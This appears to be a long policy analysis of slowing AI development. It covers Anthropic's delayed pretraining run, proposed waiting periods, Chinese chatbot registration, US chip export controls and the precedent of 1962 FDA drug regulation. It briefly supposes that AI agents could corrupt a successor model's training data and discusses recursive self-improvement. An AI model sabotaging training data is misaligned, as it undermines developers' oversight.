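Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, so pass-through is between 5 and 7 percent.

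Pass-through is this low because most research continues. Anthropic's researchers can still use the company's best existing models. They can test ideas in small experiments, and the company can move chips from the postponed run to that work. The run that starts in January can use everything they have learned since November. The main loss is the extra help researchers would have had from the next model if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

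With a 25 percent speed-up, the formula above would convert 42 days into a delay of 8.4 days. The AI Futures Project's lower figure therefore implies either that the next model would provide a smaller speed-up or that better methods would recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, pass-through for the company would have been close to one.

These estimates cover different numbers of delays, so they don't show that a 14-day wait slows AI progress more than a 6-week postponement. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run once. The 2-week estimate adds up the effects of many waits, one after every improvement until AI can fully automate AI research. In the invented example, a single 14-day wait delays progress by less than 3 days.

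Anthropic's commitment is also weaker than the rule in the simulation. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and calls this assumption generous. Anthropic has promised to wait only after models that advance the frontier, and it may end the experiment before AI reaches either milestone.

All these figures are projections, and nobody has measured how much any of the 2026 pauses delayed later models. Lifland describes the waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The group also failed to predict, in its August forecasts, the acceleration that followed. If each new system helps researchers more than the simulation assumes, waiting delays progress more. In the simple formula, a 14-day wait for a system that doubled research speed would delay progress by 7 days instead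 of 2.8.

### A speed limit in law

Amodei first made the case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He wrote that current models can, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, then coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian ones, but he did not propose that companies halt training.

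The November essay proposed making part of this federal law. The 60- to 90-day waiting period would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a government agency could make it much longer. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, which then builds its own, without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has long used AI for ordinary parts of building models, such as writing code to filter training data, and Amodei regards this and full recursive self-improvement as two ends of a wide range.

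Besides the waiting period, the law would require developers to assess risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing, and wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

The law's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "significantly greater". A company could divide one large advance into several updates, each too small to trigger the wait. The AI Futures Project applies the wait to every improvement in its estimates, so a law with Amodei's wording would probably cause less delay than it estimates. Even its estimated delay is only about five months at the later milestone, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

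Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

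They also disagree about what the government should limit. Amodei wants it to block models whose safety and security measures are no longer adequate for their capabilities. Lifland agrees it should have this power, but expects officials and companies to dispute such decisions because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

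A computing cap limits the experiments that continue while a pretraining run waits. Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap would cut the computing for such work at their example company by more than three-quarters. Their rough estimate of the delay is therefore about a year, far longer than the estimates for a 60- to 90-day wait.

To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to sort computing by purpose, which is difficult when the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. Companies may also resist inspection, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check of its computing.

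On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would delay development only once AI approached it, whereas a waiting period would apply to the next frontier model.

### Public release as a condition

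Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would start the 90 days when a model is publicly released, not when its training ends. In the earlier example, the company finishes training a model in month 6 and releases it in month 8. Its researchers could use the model from month 9 under Amodei's rule and from month 11 under Patel's.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. A developer that can't detect a customer using a model to make a biological weapon probably can't detect AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. Public use would help developers find alignment problems, show voters and officials how capable AI had become, and keep the leading company from holding an advantage that outsiders couldn't see.

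The rule would let a company keep a model private if it did not use that model to develop another. Patel also accepts that a public version might refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work while American developers waited. Those rivals could still train on the model's other answers.

Patel's condition would in effect ban a company from using a model for AI development if the company considered it too dangerous ever to release. Some people think the leading companies already have such models, or will within months. The condition would also keep Anthropic's new frontier models out of capabilities research while its pause on general releases lasts, however many days had passed since training ended.

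The condition could also weaken safety at release. A company eager to use a new model in its own research would have a reason to rush the public launch, perhaps before the model's filters were ready. Patel wants developers to take the time they need for safeguards, but under this condition each week of that work would also delay the company's own use of the model. The condition might therefore need a separate release test of the kind Amodei proposes.

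### Rivals that do not wait

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026, Axios reports. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what several developers do. By June, Anthropic favoured a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

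The November postponement went further than that condition required, since Anthropic acted alone. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may have lost less ground than that, since OpenAI had also lost training time that autumn. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although a single day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

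In an open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

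Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and doubted that Amodei really wanted one. He had American rivals in mind as well as China, and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. A federal waiting period would address the objection about Musk, because his company would have to obey it. This is one reason to start with domestic law, as the AI Futures Project suggests, even without an international agreement.

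American law would not bind Chinese developers, who are about 4 to 8 months behind by the AI Futures Project's estimate. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a 60- to 90-day wait in the United States would make American companies lose about 2 months of that lead by the time AI could fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months by the white-collar milestone. The later loss could erase a 4-month lead. The losses would be smaller if Chinese developers slowed down too.

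In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, because it is far enough ahead and has other ways to restrain China. But Mowshowitz is less convinced by Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set a good example, arguing that Anthropic's progress pushes competitors to go faster and that the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still far too low.

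Lifland thinks safety would require years of slower development, much longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

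## China: registration before release and limits on imported chips

An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers, but they already face two other rules. China requires companies to register a chatbot before offering it to the public, which can delay a release. The United States limits the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, which can delay training runs or make them smaller.

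### How registration works

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require companies to assess the safety of a public service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost every public chatbot.

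The company runs its own tests on the model before applying. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national office. Officials can run their own tests before they issue a registration number. A company that builds an app on another firm's registered model needs only a simpler local filing.

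The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, give it to its staff and sell it abroad without registering it.

The measures set no deadline for a decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The CAC registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, or about 14 and then 20 a month, but these totals don't show how long each applicant waited.

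### The chatbots that waited in 2023

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August. Three other large developers waited almost as long.

| Chatbot | Presented | Opened to the public | Wait | Newer model announced during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | March 16 | August 31 | 168 days | Ernie 3.5, June |
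| SenseChat (SenseTime) | April 10 | August 31 | 143 days | SenseChat 2.0, July |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba) | April 11 | September 13 | 155 days | Qwen-7B, August |
| Spark (iFlytek) | May 6 | September 5 | 122 days | Spark 2.0, August |

All four opened within a month of the measures taking effect, two of them on the same day. They had started at different times, so permission explains the close release dates much better than the state of each product does.

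Waiting for permission probably doesn't explain all of Baidu's 168-day delay. Baidu used recorded demonstrations at the March presentation, which suggests that Ernie Bot still needed work, and it let invited users and some businesses try the chatbot during the wait. The CAC didn't publish its first draft of the measures until April 11, so for much of the spring companies were waiting for the government to finish writing the procedure.

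The companies kept developing models while they waited. Each announced a newer model before its chatbot opened to the public, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B 41 days before the public could use Tongyi Qianwen. Registration therefore worked like rule A in the earlier example, although it may still have deprived the companies of revenue and training data.

Later models seem to have been delayed less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and added the model to its app on the same day in January 2025.

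The procedure could affect training in one way, through its rules on data. Under the 2024 standard, developers are to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and avoid sources with too much illegal content. A developer that discovered a bad source after pretraining might in principle have to train again, but filters and further post-training are remedies that take much less compute.

### Chip controls since October 2022

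On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated about as fast as the banned versions. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the link-speed test and so restricted those chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that BIS also extended its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

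The Biden administration tightened the controls twice more. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to most of the world and added a control on the weights of some closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new parts of that framework. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, Chinese-owned companies still needed licences for advanced chips wherever the companies were located, under a 2023 rule that BIS restated in May 2026. In April 2025, the administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it agreed to grant them.

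The largest loosening came on January 15, 2026, when BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them. The H200 is a much stronger chip, one generation behind Nvidia's best. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote use.

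China's government has also limited chip imports. In September 2025 the CAC, the agency that registers chatbots, told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese policy therefore causes some of the shortage.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls did not stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to 1 million chips.

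Nanos and colleagues rely partly on public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the difference could have an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they consider too expensive for anything except AI equipment. They estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check.

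Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad until November 2026. In July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS began reviewing rented computing, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). As in the dispute over Claude Fable, BIS's authority over remote access was uncertain.

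On November 16, BIS announced a rule, effective three days later, that restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of chips being sent on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI means super intelligence). The rule is an unusually clear case of a government trying to slow development rather than a release.

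Operators have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. It suggests that Chinese developers may move training back to China and use foreign data centres to serve customers. The rule is too recent to have affected any model now on the market.

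### Delayed and smaller training runs

Chinese developers have said they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

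In the clearest report of a delay, the Financial Times said in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after repeatedly failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so the Chinese and US governments both contributed to the delay.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train some leading models, along with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

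| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

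Training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing as training Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 took about 120 times as much. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but the Kimi run would still be much smaller than the American ones even if the errors were large. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing, which shows how much training methods had improved in under three years.

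Chip supply can't directly explain why the Kimi run was so small. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. At the speed implied by DeepSeek's figures, the same chips could fully train Kimi K2 Thinking in about ten weeks, and a large Chinese developer has many more. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments researchers run beforehand and how many customers a company can serve. Developers may also choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run.

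Lower investment is another possible cause. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. Those figures omit much of what China's government and large technology companies spend from their own budgets. The controls may also have discouraged investors.

### How far behind Chinese models are

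Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no more than one point higher. The lag was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

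A more recent estimate, based on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, counting from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

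The two figures differ mainly because they cover different times. Epoch AI's average includes the long wait to match GPT-4 and ends before 2026, while Raschka's figure describes a single day. Epoch AI also compared China with the United States, while Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, though the best open-weight model is Chinese. The counting rules don't explain why Raschka's figure is shorter. Raschka counts from the first day an American model reached the score, and Epoch AI counts from the last day the American lead was negligible, so Raschka's method would give an equal or longer lag on the same data.

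Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, which falls between the two. However, Epoch AI counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores could plausibly be due to chance. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. It also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones.

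As with Anthropic's internal lead, the same gap in ECI points equals fewer months when progress is faster. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, or about seven months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models arrived. At twice that rate, it would be about three and a half months.

The gap can look even smaller as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April that Chinese models were still several months or more behind. Both claims can be right, because raising a test score by a few percent can take months.

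All these lags compare public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had models about two months ahead of the public's. If that was true of Fable 5.1, Moonshot was about five months behind Anthropic's development on December 3, less the time Moonshot had held its own model before release. American safety testing and withdrawals can therefore shrink the public lag, and Chinese registration could lengthen it, even if Chinese companies develop models at the same pace as before.

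### What a steady lag can't show

A steady lag of seven months could mean that Chinese developers would be two months behind with unlimited chips and that the controls add five more. It could also mean that the controls do nothing and that Chinese developers need seven months to reproduce what American companies have released.

Past data can't separate the effects of registration from those of the chip controls. Epoch AI's capability data start in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so they don't show the lag before the controls. The controls also took time to have an effect, because Chinese companies could buy A800 and H800 chips for another year and keep using them afterwards.

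Some developers who can buy any chips they like have still trailed Chinese developers, so free access to chips clearly isn't enough to keep up. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the proprietary leader's trend on December 3, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025 with an ECI score of about 135, below the score DeepSeek-R1 had reached four months earlier. But Moonshot may be better at training models than Amazon or Mistral, and with more chips it might have been even closer to the leaders.

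People who think the controls work can point to the small training runs, DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips and the developers' own complaints. No Chinese model led ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025. The narrowing in 2026 also fits their view, because it came after the United States had loosened its rules and while Chinese companies were renting chips abroad. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Nvidia's best chips in Thailand, the model's success is evidence of a gap in the controls, but only weak evidence of what Moonshot could have done without those chips.

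Critics reply that gaps this large make the controls largely ineffective, and that scarcity has pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods and given Huawei a protected market. Copying American models also makes capability depend less on chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Anthropic favours tighter chip controls and had reason to publicise this, but if the accusation is right, part of the lag depends on how quickly Chinese companies can learn from American releases.

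The evidence from inside the companies is stronger than the evidence from the lag. It shows that the controls have probably slowed Chinese development somewhat, but not by how many months. The November rule may allow a better test. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027 while Amazon and Mistral do not, lost access to rented chips would be a plausible cause, provided that American companies have not also changed what they publicly release.

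### Who a restriction delays

A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get what it withholds. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this for a company deciding whether to release an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. If the company withholds it, each group eventually finds an adequate substitute by developing, stealing, copying or buying one. A group that finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is:

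e^(−λt)

Immediate release helps most the group whose members would otherwise be more likely to still lack a substitute. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70. After one year of withholding, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding holds back defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, 82 percent of attackers and 22 percent of defenders would still lack one, so withholding mostly holds back attackers.

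Attackers' ability to find substitutes faster is not enough to justify releasing a model. Publishing a model also helps low-skilled criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall published weights. Commey's rates are illustrative, and the best policy depends heavily on them. Keeping the model under the company's control was best in 8 percent of the cases tested with narrow ranges of assumptions and 32 percent with wide ones.

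The Chinese lag matters for plans like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a model first. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, and the company keeps the model private for as long as they need, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute is:

μ / (μ + λ)

Commey's main value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders need almost five months on average. If attackers need seven months on average to find a substitute, defenders finish first 59 percent of the time. If attackers need only 93 days, the figure falls to 39 percent. These percentages are rough, because developers can't copy the answers of a withheld model, so substitutes for it may take longer than the public lag suggests. Commey's formulas also treat the attackers' and defenders' waits as independent, but an open-weight substitute reaches both on the same day.

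A large Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia or Thailand, but a university laboratory or a small start-up usually couldn't afford to. Before November 2026, the chip controls therefore probably delayed those smaller groups more than the leading developers whose models the United States most wanted to slow.

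## Drug and device approval in the United States

Most AI rules are too new to show how regulation affects development over many years. Kevin Hassett compared the White House's planned AI testing order to American drug law, which has a much longer record.

Drug records also separate stages that are hard to tell apart in AI. A company must file a plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and it must apply for permission to sell the drug after the trials. Records show the dates of both filings and of the FDA's decision. If only the time between application and approval grows, drugs reach patients later but companies develop as many as before. If fewer drugs enter trials, or fewer succeed in them, there are fewer to sell, however quickly the FDA reviews applications.

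### What changed in 1962

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe. It could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, or 180 at most. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked, and it hardly supervised trials. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) describes how more than 1,200 American doctors received the sedative thalidomide as an experimental drug and gave it to about 20,000 patients. The doctors didn't have to tell patients that it was experimental. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market, but ten babies in the United States were born with deformities after their mothers took these experimental tablets. Many more babies were born with deformities in Europe.

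Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which President Kennedy signed on October 10, 1962. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. A drug could no longer go on sale automatically once the FDA's review deadline passed. Companies also had to submit their plan to the FDA before a drug's first human trial, and the FDA gained the power to stop or change a trial at any time.

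The amendments therefore did more than rule A in the earlier example, which only adds testing to a finished product. Drug companies rely mainly on trials in people to learn whether a drug works, so controlling those trials also means controlling development. Producing the evidence also became much more expensive. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

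### Peltzman's estimate

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug based on a single chemical that nobody has sold before. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many would have appeared if Congress had not changed the law.

Peltzman assumed that companies want to have a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how much medicine they expect to sell. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have:

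new drugs = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already introduced)

The number of drugs wanted depends on prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier, because developing a drug took about two years before 1962. Fitting the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 gave a *k* of 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. With data from after 1962, the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 16, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

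Peltzman then estimated the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between what a drug is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, he put the loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

### Late drugs and missing drugs

Peltzman counted drugs by the year they went on sale, so some of the missing 25 may only have been late. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, estimated that the time from first spending on a drug to its launch rose from 4 years in 1962 to 8 years in 1970. Drugs launched in 1962 had therefore begun in about 1958, and those launched in 1970 in about 1962, so eight years of launches came from only four years of new projects. If companies had started as many projects as before, with the same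 success rate, this delay alone would have cut launches by half, compared with the actual shortfall of 61 percent from Peltzman's prediction.

A delay reduces the number of launches per year only while it is growing. Grabowski and colleagues' estimates of the delay level off at 8 years from 1970, so launches should then have recovered to about 41 a year. But *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports only 17 approvals a year for 1965 to 1970 and afterwards. The amendments, or something else that changed at about the same time, had reduced the number of drugs that companies brought through development.

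More drugs were failing in trials. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, according to figures that Grabowski and colleagues cite. Of the drugs that entered trials after the amendments, fewer than one in ten did. At those rates, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield less than a third as many products. Some of the additional failures were presumably drugs that didn't work, which Congress wanted to keep off the market. In other cases, the cost of proving that a drug worked may have exceeded its expected sales.

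Drug companies' research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. Someone who tracked only research effort would therefore have missed the slowdown, much as someone who tracks only training compute can miss a change in AI progress.

### Whether the missing drugs worked

If the amendments had kept only useless drugs off the market, patients would have lost nothing. Peltzman checked whether this was the case using the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. Of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962, 16 seemed to be ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman included every doubtful case in these counts.

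The proportion of bad drugs therefore fell from 20 percent to about 10 percent. At those rates, about 33 of the 41 drugs a year predicted without the amendments would have been useful, compared with 14 or 15 of the actual 16. About 18 of the 25 missing drugs would have been useful if they had resembled the drugs of 1960 to 1962.

Hospital purchases support the same conclusion. Many hospitals had expert committees to choose drugs. A year after launch, drugs introduced before 1962 made up 5.6 percent of sales to hospitals in their categories, compared with 14 percent of sales to other buyers. Three years later, the hospital share had doubled to 11.8 percent. If the committees had been avoiding useless drugs, that share should have stayed low.

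The FDA maintained in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. No agreed list of important drugs exists, but Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs' share of sales had fallen along with their number. The 233 drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 percent of drug sales at the end of that period, while the 76 introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for 5.5 percent. If only minor drugs had been lost, the number would have fallen much more than the share of sales.

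However, sales are an imperfect guide to medical value. Gieringer points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines once sold very well. This objection weakens Peltzman's dollar figures more than the medical association's evaluations.

### Other causes of the decline

The number of new drugs peaked at 63 in 1959 and had already fallen to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. Peltzman's equation reproduces this fall, but that is weak support for the equation because Peltzman had fitted it to those same years.

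The equation also includes only the demand for drugs. Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman attributed every other change after 1962 to regulation. Researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries, and advances in science had made safety tests more elaborate and expensive. Thalidomide had also made companies, doctors and patients more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that there would have been fewer adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

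New drugs also became rarer in countries the American law did not cover. Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with one of them, Britain, to separate the law's effect from other causes. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. British companies had access to the same science, and British doctors had prescribed thalidomide.

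The table shows company research spending per new drug, calculated from the drugs per dollar that Grabowski and colleagues report. They compared the number of new drugs with research spending about five years earlier. They assigned each drug to the country where it was discovered, because otherwise a shortage of new American drugs would have made British research look less productive too.

| Period of launch | United States, research cost per new drug (millions of 1963 dollars) | Britain, research cost per new drug (millions of 1963 dollars) |
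|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost per drug rose almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The British increase supports the critics who thought Peltzman blamed the amendments for too much. But the American increase was 2.1 times as large, and causes other than the amendments should have affected both countries.

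Grabowski and colleagues reached a similar result with a regression that used Britain's trend as the counterfactual, an early method similar to difference-in-differences. They estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. The estimate changed little when they allowed for longer development times, so companies were getting fewer drugs for their money as well as later ones.

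The estimate could be too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States and paid some of the costs of American regulation. However, it depends on only two years of British data from before 1962. Gieringer reports that the economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation had reduced new drug introductions by 60 percent, almost the same as Peltzman's 61 percent.

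### The drug lag

By the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag", in which drugs went on sale in the United States months or years later than abroad. The average time the FDA took to approve a successful application had risen from 7 months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967. In 1980, the government's General Accounting Office compared the United States with five other countries and found that approval took 6 to 18 months less in four of them.

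William Wardell, a pharmacologist, and Louis Lasagna compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from. Wardell found that the United States lagged much further behind Britain in heart drugs than in antibiotics, whose effectiveness is presumably easier to prove. American companies also introduced a growing share of their own discoveries in Britain first.

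Drug lag is the medical equivalent of regional delay in AI, so it doesn't measure how quickly researchers are inventing drugs. It also misses some of the harm. Peltzman notes that the cost of American approval could lead a company to abandon a drug for both markets, in which case the measured lag is zero.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provides a useful reverse test because it aimed to reduce a regulatory delay rather than add one. It let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster reviews of applications, with target times for its decisions. It was not meant to shorten the trials that come before an application.

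Drug reviews became much faster after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The average approval time was about 30 months or more in most of the eight years before the act and about 20.8 months from 1993 to 1996, according to Cantor (1997), *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year before the act, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues. At that rate, a 30-month review would still have taken about 28 months after four years. By 2012 the average was 13.3 months, according to the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research.

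Cantor also found that the FDA approved a third more new drugs after the law, but this doesn't show that companies were developing more. When the average review shrinks by 9 months over four years, the FDA decides on almost five years' worth of applications in that time. Even if companies applied at a constant rate, approvals would temporarily rise by about 19 percent, which is more than half of the increase. The rest probably wasn't a response to the law either, because most drugs approved by 1996 must have entered human trials before Congress passed it.

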